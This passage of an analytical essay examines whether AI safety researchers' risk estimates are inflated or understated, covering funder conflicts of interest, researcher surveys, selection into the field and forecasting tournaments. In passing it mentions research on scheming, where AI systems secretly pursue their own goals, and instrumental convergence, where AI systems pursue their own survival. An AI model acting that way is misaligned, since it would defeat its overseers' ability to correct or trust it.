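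Another reader cited a Senate hearing at which Senator Gary Peters asked three witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, answered that he didn't know. Some readers thought he had dodged the question. Others noticed that the senator had finished by asking how fast AI was moving, and that Matheny's reply was about when AGI might arrive. The readers could not agree on whether he had held anything back, even though they could all watch the video.

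In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares described a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that they were much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

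### Softer statements and lower estimates

An adviser who privately has a p(doom) of 30% but talks only about biological weapons has softened their public statements without changing their estimate. The distinction matters because the charge that safety people inflate risk is mostly about their estimates. If they regularly say less than they believe, the crudest version of the charge, that they consciously exaggerate, is probably wrong about most of them. But this evidence doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, since the adviser's 30% could itself be much too high even if the public hears a milder version of it.

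Geoffrey Hinton has given both a lower and a higher estimate of the risk from AI. According to *The Problem*, a summary of MIRI's case, he said that if he were advising governments he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10%. In April 2024 he said that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. Part of the gap may be because only the lower figure has a deadline. He may also have thought that the estimate he gave a government should take into account the views of his less worried colleagues, which is reasonable and isn't concealment. But a reader who knew only the 10% figure would be wrong about what Hinton himself believed.

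Softened statements can eventually lower other people's estimates, because newcomers who defer to respected figures will start from the trimmed numbers.

### Why people speak mildly

People usually tone down alarming claims because they worry that others might stop listening. Soares advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend of Soares who helped write the bill concluded that it was slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have survived. Soares concluded that it was too mild for politicians to see its purpose. If people really believed that everyone was going to die, he asked, why would they propose annual reports? He admitted that the veto was consistent with both explanations.

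Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, disagreed with Soares in the forum discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thought a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and he couldn't see which opponents it would have won over, since AI companies and their investors had led the lobbying. He also thought Soares was wrong to recommend presenting concerns as obvious, because people who find a claim contentious get annoyed when a speaker treats it as settled, and they stop raising their real objections.

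Political hostility also gives people a reason to soften their claims. Several members of Congress praised Soares and Yudkowsky's book in private, but at the time of the essay none would endorse it publicly. Alexander Berger told Smith that the label "effective altruist" now carries a lot of baggage. An adviser who hopes to work in government has reason to avoid sounding like a member of that movement, especially since critics on the American right began tracing its donors. Tyre speculated that Matheny might have feared that people would brand him a kook and keep him and his friends out of positions of power.

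Safety groups that test AI systems also need the companies' cooperation. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). But it still depends on the companies for access to unreleased models, without which it would have much less to test. OpenAI chose Redwood as one of the outside groups to analyse the Hugging Face breach, and might not have chosen a group that was campaigning to shut OpenAI down. Leahy and Alfour thought people also kept quiet to preserve their influence inside the companies.

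Contracts have sometimes enforced silence more directly. OpenAI's exit agreements are the best-known example, but *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes a claim that Anthropic's severance agreements also included concealed promises not to criticise the company, and that Anthropic dropped them only after the public criticism of OpenAI.

Funders' worries about their reputation, discussed above in connection with refused grants, may also affect people who never lose a grant. The participant who accused Open Philanthropy of restraining plain speakers said that people close to the funder habitually checked with one another before saying anything in public. In this person's experience, the group criticised action much more readily than inaction, which would discourage useful warnings as well as rash ones.

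In academic machine learning, a reviewer can check how often a model deceived its users in an experiment, but cannot check a claim that deceptive models could end civilisation. A researcher who wants a paper accepted will therefore tend to report the experiment and leave out the extinction risk. This affects what researchers publish more than what they believe. Neither Soares nor Leahy and Alfour discuss this pressure, and it is hard to tell how often researchers cut passages about extinction risk because they expect trouble from reviewers and how often because the passages don't belong in the paper.

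### What could lower the estimate itself

A shareholding, a marriage or an enjoyable job is a constant influence, so it is more likely to affect what a person thinks than fear of looking foolish in front of a senator, which mostly affects what the person says to the senator. Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism, pointed out two such conflicts of interest in 2025.

One was that some grantmakers have money in AI companies. After a brief look, he reported financial conflicts at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, and none at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker. He gave no details for Manifund. For the other two, the main facts are public. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* points out that Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic.

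Open Philanthropy's staff are harder to check, because readers can't learn from a public summary of its rules how many of them own shares in AI companies. Its old *Conflict of Interest Policy* had a section on personal financial investments, which shows that it expected such conflicts to arise. The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, acknowledges that many team members are involved in, or have close personal ties to, organisations that benefit from its grants.

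Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former leader, has disclosed more about his conflicts of interest than most. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him. He has said that his wife holds significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI, but has declined to say how much. He accepts that the conflict may affect his views, and objects only when people assume his marriage means he must agree with Anthropic on a particular issue. Dickens thought friendships between Open Philanthropy's leaders and Anthropic's were possibly a bigger conflict than money.

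One reply to Dickens was that nearly every investor now has a stake in AI, because AI companies make up so much of the stock market. That is true, but some investors have far more at stake than others. If a pause in AI development halved the value of AI shares, someone with $200,000 in a pension fund, a third of it in AI companies, would lose about $33,000, while someone with $5 million in Anthropic shares would lose $2.5 million.

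It is unclear how much these stakes have lowered anyone's estimate. Tallinn has funded some of the most pessimistic work in the field despite his investment. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. But Coefficient could have turned the group down because it disagreed with the group's strategy, or because Moskovitz disliked controversy.

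Dickens also argued that many safety researchers trained in machine learning, love doing it, and tend to conclude that machine learning research is the best way to make AI safe. A pause would take that work away from them. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind answered that people who only wanted enjoyable machine learning work could find plenty of it elsewhere. This is a good reply to the suggestion that safety researchers joined the field insincerely, but it doesn't show that they judge a pause fairly now.

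For someone who loves safety research, the most comfortable belief is that the danger is serious but experiments can reduce it. This would make p(doom) estimates of both 0.1% and 99% unattractive, much as the funders' preferences do. The love of research probably doesn't push p(doom) toward zero, because a researcher who thought there was no danger would have no reason to do safety work.

The DeepMind researcher also thought it would be psychologically unhealthy to feel the full weight of the danger every time AI advanced. In his view, people who did would burn out fairly quickly, so those who remain largely don't. If burnout is also more common among people with high estimates of the risk, it would lower the field's average estimate even if nobody changed their mind.

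Financial conflicts of interest may soon grow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer valued at $37.8 billion in March 2026, and many employees have made smaller pledges. Karnofsky has noted that these employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review Anthropic's safety claims. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, found no published policy on such donations at the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI or MIRI. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026) argues that the money could shape the organisations meant to oversee the company without anyone intending it. Reviewers whose donors work at Anthropic can tell which findings would upset those donors without being threatened.

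### How far to trust the witnesses

Most of this testimony is second-hand. Leahy and Alfour named few of the people whose private views they reported, and Soares said he was not free to share all the details of his dinners. Both accounts also come from people who want the field to speak out more. Leahy and Alfour were asking others to join their call for a halt, and Soares's essay ended with a request to pre-order his book. Control AI's website did not at first identify who ran the campaign, and later listed a director who also worked at Conjecture. This is awkward for advocates of openness, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about other people.

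The people who call for courage also have unusually high estimates of p(doom). *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* puts the institute's at about 99%. To someone that worried, a colleague who sincerely believes 10% and speaks accordingly may look timid. Soares has tried to avoid this mistake by asking speakers to describe the situation plainly as they see it, not to cause as much concern as they can. But he can't see their private estimates, and alarmed people are probably more willing than sceptical ones to confide in him.

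His evidence that blunt warnings are well received is better, though limited. Of seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky approached about the book, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. Most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom they approached declined to comment. The praise suggests that some cautious speakers overestimate the risks of speaking bluntly, but it is little evidence of whether the warnings are accurate.

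People's statements about their own conduct deserve more weight. A curator of the forum LessWrong told Soares that they had sometimes been more cautious in public than they now wished, partly because others had advised them to be careful. Hinton's two numbers are another direct example. Berger may be a third, since he told Smith that his organisation took up AI safety about ten years ago because it was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Soares considers that argument cowardly when the speaker thinks the danger is substantial, but Berger was describing what the funder thought at the time, perhaps accurately.

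People who are less worried also report pressure. A forum writer examining the probability of an AI catastrophe felt that people in their circle expected them simply to accept Soares's argument against the step-by-step method behind Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, said he wasn't very concerned about a violent AI takeover, put the chance of AI being bad for humanity overall at 15%, and supported faster AI development. Critics then debated whether he cared about the risk at all. Dickens, one of those critics, admitted that Epoch was attracting criticism because it was unusually honest about its motives. After criticising Open Philanthropy, Dickens himself stayed away from the forum for three days, anxious that people would be angry with him.

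Reports that both more worried and less worried people keep quiet don't show whether public statements overstate or understate the field's average concern. Suppose that 20 of a field's 100 members have a p(doom) of 40% and the other 80 have 5%, for an average of 12%. If half of the worried members keep quiet, the average among those who speak falls to about 9%. If half of the less worried members keep quiet instead, it rises to about 17%. If half of each group keeps quiet, it stays at 12%. Personal accounts can establish that some people in both groups hold back, but nobody has counted how many do.

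### Which way the pressure runs in each job

The pressures differ so much between jobs that a single verdict on the field would be misleading. The table orders five roles by how strongly their incentives seem to favour alarm, strongest first. The ranking is a judgement based on the incentives described so far, and nobody has measured it.

| Role | Main pressure upward | Main pressure downward | Likely result |
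|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | Supporters and donors who respond to alarm; a reputation built on one message | Ridicule from officials and journalists | Higher estimates and stronger statements |
| Nonprofit researcher | Pay from worried donors; deference to alarmed leaders | Need for access to models; love of machine learning; possible jobs at AI companies | Estimates in the middle or slightly high; careful statements |
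| Grantmaker | A job that exists because of the danger; worried colleagues | Shares or friends in AI companies; the donor's reputation | Estimates pulled toward the middle; cautious statements |
| Academic | Grants for safety research | Peer review; colleagues who dislike speculation | Little change in estimates; milder statements |
| Policy adviser | Pay from funders who are worried about AI | Officials' reactions; future government jobs; political hostility | Little change in estimates; much milder statements |

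The table's placements of campaigners and policy advisers, at the top and bottom, are the most certain. A campaigner who became less worried would have to disappoint the people who made the campaign possible, while a policy adviser meets people every week who might stop listening to anything that sounds like science fiction. The grantmaker's position is the least certain because it depends on shareholdings and friendships that outsiders can't see. Some people's incentives will also differ from those typical of their role. A professor with tenure and a bestselling book about extinction has a campaigner's incentives, and an engineer at a nonprofit who is applying to Anthropic may have less incentive to express alarm than the table suggests.

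If the ranking is right, policy advisers should give a noticeably higher p(doom) anonymously than under their own names, and academics a somewhat higher one. Campaigners should give about the same number either way, because the pressure on them affects what they believe.

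## What surveys show about who enters the field and who leaves

Campaigners, researchers and policy advisers may differ partly because different kinds of people enter and leave each job.

Suppose a discipline has 10,000 researchers, of whom 6,000 put p(doom) at 1%, 3,000 at 10% and 1,000 at 50%, for an average of 8.6%. More worried researchers are more interested in safety work, so 0.1% of the first group, 2% of the second and 10% of the third take safety jobs. A few years later, half of the recruits from the two less worried groups have left for other work.

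| p(doom) | In the discipline | Join the safety field | Still there later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 6 | 3 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 60 | 30 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 166 | 133 |
| Average p(doom) | 8.6% | 34% | 40% |

The recruits' average is about four times the discipline's when they start work. Departures then raise it by another six points, although none of the 133 people who remain has changed their beliefs.

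In a 2007 essay, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky compared groups that lose members to a cloud of atoms, which physicists can cool by letting the fastest atoms escape. He suggested that a group loses its doubters in a similar way after an embarrassment such as a failed prophecy. The people who stay are more committed on average and no longer have moderate colleagues to hold them back, so their views may become more extreme. He concluded that groups should tolerate dissenters for longer than feels natural, because once one oddball leaves, someone else becomes the oddball.

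Yudkowsky offered this as an alternative to a famous explanation from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues. They had observed a small group that expected a great flood in December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. They reported that the believers began seeking converts when no flood came, and argued that people ease the discomfort of being wrong by persuading others. In 2025 the researcher Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that the group had broken up and its leader had recanted. Yudkowsky's mechanism doesn't depend on that case, since it requires only that doubters leave sooner than believers. But his essay argues by analogy, and he didn't measure anyone's beliefs.

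### What AI researchers in general think

Surveys of AI researchers show how worried the field's potential recruits are. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series, starting in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. AI Impacts published the next round's results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

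For that round, the team wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. Respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average estimate was 18.3%, and the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier.

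The median's doubling from 5% to 10% overstates the rise, because the average was already 16.2% in 2023. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump that far when a modest share of respondents change their answers.

Most of these researchers don't depend on AI safety donors, yet their typical answer falls within the 5% to 50% range of the judges in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. If the respondents were typical of everyone invited, more than 5,000 published AI researchers would put the risk at 25% or more, compared with about 600 technical staff in the safety field in 2025.

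Selection could therefore fill the field with worried people even without large differences in how likely people are to join. Suppose that, compared with researchers who put the risk below 10%, those who put it at 25% or more are five times as likely to take a safety job, and those in between are twice as likely. Then 57% of recruits would have estimates of 25% or more, compared with 26% of the researchers they came from.

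A high p(doom) doesn't show what someone wants to happen. A person who puts it at 10% may be a safety researcher or may hope for faster progress. When asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

AI researchers are not a neutral sample, because they chose to build AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of them may include too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential, which could make the surveys' timelines too short and their risk estimates too low. The 2024 survey probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where Grace's team found people to survey.

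### Objections to Grace's survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and that some researchers thought the funding had influenced the questions in the 2023 round.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He believed that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered but later regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how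 it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, then at Hugging Face, complained that the team had not invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics.

Grace replied that people should know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real possibility, and that at least one survey should ask them. On the question of bias, she said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to destroy humanity, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think.

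AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gave a fuller answer in October 2025. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit because the survey mentioned extinction. The best evidence in the *FAQ* comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people. They had no particular cause to promote, and their median estimate of the risk was also 5%. Only about a tenth of respondents said the subject was a special interest of theirs.

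The remaining problem is that some people, such as Dietterich, decline because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested to Grace that such people might make up 10% of nonrespondents, though she doubted the share was that high. Even if it were, and all of them would have given very low answers, the true median would be roughly the 45th percentile of the answers received, provided the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents. On one set of extinction questions, AI Impacts found that the 45th percentile was still 5%. Such refusals are therefore unlikely to move the median much unless the other nonrespondents are also less worried than the people who replied.

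The wording of the question is a bigger worry. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), a forum post, describes a 2023 survey by that institute on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they were asked for a "1 in X" chance and given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. This gap shows that many people have no settled number in mind. It doesn't show which format is more accurate, because examples of very rare events probably pull answers down, while a percentage scale makes 1% feel like the smallest natural reply. AI Impacts gets similar results from several versions of its question, but those versions differ more in what they ask about than in how people write the answer.

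Grace argued that the team had little reason to please funders because funding for this kind of work had been easy to find. Much of the money went to respondents, who were paid about $50 each to reduce bias. This is a good answer to the suggestion that she tilted the results, but it is less useful for judging which surveys get funded at all. A team that wanted to ask 20,000 researchers whether fear of extinction was distracting them might have found it harder to raise the money.

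### What worries researchers most

Researchers at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries a question that didn't mention extinction, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. According to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3.4% named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. More researchers named hype (5.1%) than existential risk.

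The share naming existential risk was about the same in universities as in companies. Another 4.0% named the difficulty of aligning or controlling AI, 2.0% named very advanced AI, and 1.0% worried about people losing control over their lives. Together, these concerns make up roughly a tenth of the answers, or less if some people mentioned more than one of them.

Critics of the AI safety field can quote the 3.4%, and its defenders can quote Grace's median of 10%, but both figures can be right. A researcher who thinks misinformation is nearly certain and extinction 10% likely might well name misinformation as the greater worry, especially in a one-sentence answer. The UCL result is good evidence that extinction is not on most AI researchers' minds, but poor evidence of the probability they would give it if asked.

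AI Impacts, a rival survey team, puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4% and objects that the UCL team chose the population itself and apparently discarded 20% of completed questionnaires. Karanam, who read and coded most of the answers, also had a view on the subject, calling existential risk a "niche, Silicon Valley ideology" that has since spread. Both teams asked questions that suited their interests and got answers their sympathisers liked.

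The definition of "catastrophe" can cause as much confusion as the form of the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. But the study could count a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and a single hurricane can cause a loss that large.

### Does knowing more make people more worried?

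Safety researchers sometimes claim that others worry less because they haven't studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested part of this claim with a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers. The 111 who answered rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and how much they agreed with nine statements. One idea was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as their own survival.

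Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

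The survey's author suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Concern may also come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Some of the ideas are the field's own vocabulary, such as "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Anyone who knows that phrase well has probably spent time among people who are worried about AI. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same data to argue that alarm comes from ignorance of how the systems work.

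The survey included a small experiment that comes closer to testing cause. Each person read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. A few minutes' reading teaches people little, so the experiment shows only that such passages don't greatly change people's views.

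Differences between groups were larger. Asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale where 5 meant strong agreement, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But every average published for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. The sample is too small and too closely connected to support conclusions about the whole profession.

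There is little better evidence about safety researchers themselves. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risk from AI, and 44 replied. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that humanity's future would lose most of its value because humanity did too little technical safety research, and a 30% chance of the same loss because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. These medians are well below the field's best-known estimates, as one would expect if the press and the public pass on the highest figures. With only 44 replies from several organisations, any comparison between employers would depend on a handful of people.

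*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closest to comparing researchers by employer. It reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers, some at the largest AI companies and some at universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

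Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased systems. They may also have joined because they already expected rapid progress, or they may benefit if others expect it. Money from AI safety donors probably doesn't explain these researchers' views, because AI companies pay them.

### A survey before and after a talk

Surveys usually question people only once. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the same people twice in one evening. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

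About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% before the talk to 60–80% afterwards. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Prior knowledge, by their own account | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
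|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The drop among experts amounts to two people and could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh Kestin's points, for example that AI systems trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier designs would have. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already heard Soares's arguments and taken them into account, so hearing them again gave them no reason to change their estimates.

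The audience selected itself, and 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no control group, such as a similar audience surveyed before and after an unrelated lecture, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the talk. People may have felt some pressure to agree with a friendly speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if people the talk didn't convince were more likely to skip the second, the results overstate the change. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors, runs an institute that warns of extinction, and had a book to sell.

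The study is still useful for assessing the inflation charge, because newcomers' estimates rose by 12 points in about an hour when nobody was paying them. A rise of that size in the year after someone joins a safety organisation would therefore not, by itself, show that the salary caused it.

The study also found that, before the talk, people who knew a lot gave about the same estimates as people who knew a little, which complicates the idea that people become more worried the more they know. This may be because people who knew the arguments but weren't worried did not attend, which would be another example of selection.

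### Why people leave

Evaporative cooling requires less worried people to leave the field more readily than more worried people, and nobody has published a count of departures from either group. The best-publicised departures are little help in testing this. Jacob Coxon, for instance, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He stopped building AI because it alarmed him, so he was not leaving the safety field.

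Some people who once worked on safety now doubt the warnings. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof, or they resemble religious ones (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). She is a sceptic with safety experience who works outside the field, but this doesn't show that scepticism made her leave OpenAI. The founders of Mechanize are a better example of sceptics leaving the field, because at least one of them had a low estimate of the risk before he left.

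Burnout from despair has the opposite effect, as the DeepMind researcher's remark implied. If half of the most worried recruits in the example had burned out and everyone else had stayed, 116 people would remain, with an average p(doom) of about 27% instead of 34%. Burnout on that scale would lower the average by more than evaporative cooling raises it.

People can also leave because colleagues make it unpleasant to stay. The best-known such complaint comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that studied threats to humanity. In December 2021, their paper *Democratising Risk* argued that the study of human extinction relied too heavily on the moral and technological assumptions of a small group, and that a wider range of people should help decide which risks matter.

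In a forum post published with the paper, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the work. She said that some readers of the draft had tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending funders, while other effective altruists had criticised it generously and in detail. She and Kemp didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified.

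The post is evidence that criticizing the field hurt at least these two critics socially. Nobody forced them out of the subject, though, and Kemp went on to write a book about the collapse of societies. Their paper criticized the field's methods and politics more than its numerical estimates. A field that drives away such critics loses people who would question its assumptions, and its estimates could then stay too low as easily as too high.

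Fellowship programmes could fill much of this gap cheaply. They have the names of thousands of former fellows, including those who later took unrelated jobs, and could ask all of them for their current p(doom) and why they stayed or left. Programmes would need to follow up with the people who left as persistently as with those who stayed, because people who have lost interest in the subject are the most likely to ignore the email.

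### Recruiting from people one knows

A close-knit field can select its members without anyone intending to. In Transformer's article on insularity, Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew, because he didn't need to check them. Friends, partners and former colleagues often work in the same few buildings in Berkeley, San Francisco and London. A sceptic who knows nobody in the field therefore starts at a disadvantage, even if nobody asks how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

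Outsiders' distaste for the field also affects who enters it. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared academics' traditional attitude to alignment work with the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Academics who felt that way would not have applied. Her remark partly describes the past, since she also said that students now flock to the subject. The MATS programme, which pairs newcomers with mentors in AI safety, has received roughly 20 times as many applications as it did three years earlier. A larger pool of applicants should make personal connections matter less in selection, though the people choosing come from the old network.

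Publishing habits add to the separation. The computer scientist David Krueger has asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish at ordinary conferences. They usually said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write conference papers, or that they were too busy. Many post their work on LessWrong instead, where readers reply quickly but tend to share the writer's assumptions.

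Some people who take AI risk seriously worry about this arrangement. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper that compares research on scheming, meaning AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals, with studies of ape language from 50 years ago. The paper warns that concerned researchers may read too much into signs of rogue behaviour, as earlier scientists did with signing chimpanzees, because a small, overlapping group writes most of the papers. It treats the risk of scheming as serious and calls for better experiments.

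Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured one part of this separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and mapped which researchers had written together. AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination, and many of them think talk of extinction distracts from these. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same group, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two groups.

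Roytburg and Miller compared the network with shuffled versions of it and found that the gap is larger than chance would produce. But most specialists write with people in their own specialty, and the study didn't compare this gap with the one between, for example, two branches of computer vision. They also classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and about half of those with two or more papers had used terms from both camps. However, they left out preprints and forum posts, where much safety research appears, so they may have missed the most isolated part of the field.

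Co-authorship doesn't show how large anyone thinks the risk is, and a safety researcher who never writes with a sceptic may still read sceptics every day. But the network suggests that these two groups, which are best placed to correct each other's estimates, seldom have to agree on the text of a paper.

### Worry, knowledge and entry

If the most worried members of the groups that critics use for comparison have already moved into safety work, their departure lowers those groups' average risk estimates. Kestin and Soares add that career choice could lower AI researchers' estimates, since someone who feared the technology would be less likely to spend a career building it. Treating the researchers' average as unbiased would therefore exaggerate any inflation in the safety field's estimates.

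The defenders also reply that studying AI causes people both to worry and to change jobs. Someone who is convinced by reading the arguments and then joins a safety organisation would arrive with a high estimate of the risk, as in the selection example, but the estimate would reflect what they had learned. The people who stayed in their old jobs would be the ones who lacked that knowledge.

An exchange between two forum users shows how hard this is to settle from experience. One described himself as an optimist who had grown steadily more pessimistic since he began working on alignment full-time, because the arguments for danger were subtle but strong. The other replied that nobody knows how many people have studied those arguments and rejected them, since such people have less reason to publicise their views. This user also offered to bet that specialists in pandemics, climate change and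 many other dangers likewise enter their fields because they are worried and rarely leave when they become less worried.

The alignment researcher's account is one of the few that describe an estimate rising after someone entered the field, but he could not tell by introspection whether learning or motivated reasoning had raised it.

An experiment could better separate the effect of knowledge from the influence of teachers and peers. A training programme with more qualified applicants than places could randomly assign people to one of two courses with the same technical material, one taught by worried researchers and the other by sceptics who know the arguments equally well. If knowledge of the subject raises estimates of risk, they should rise in both courses. If they rise only in the first course, or fall in the second, teachers and peers account for much of the change.

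## What forecasting tournaments show

Nobody has run such an experiment. The closest attempt is probably the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. It paid specialists and generalists to argue about threats to humanity for four months. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who had built their records mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics. The rest were experts, including well-published AI researchers and people at think tanks who study threats to human survival.

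These experts overlapped with AI safety staff but were not a sample of them. About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

### Four months of argument

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate teams, and then in mixed ones. In the last stage, each team read another team's written arguments.

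The institute could reward accurate forecasts on questions with an early deadline. Rewarding accuracy was impractical for dates as distant as 2100, so for those it used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants scored higher the closer these predictions were to the others' actual forecasts. The institute also gave prizes for good written arguments.

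Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing other people's views. An expert with a p(doom) of 10% could get a perfect score on the question, without lowering that estimate, by correctly guessing that the experts' median would be 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. The method therefore encouraged participants to listen to the other side but gave them little reason to agree with it.

The table shows the final medians for AI. "Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

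| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts' estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and that neither group materially changed the other's views. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear war and biological threats, which suggests that people who study a danger tend to rate it higher, but the gap was much wider for AI.

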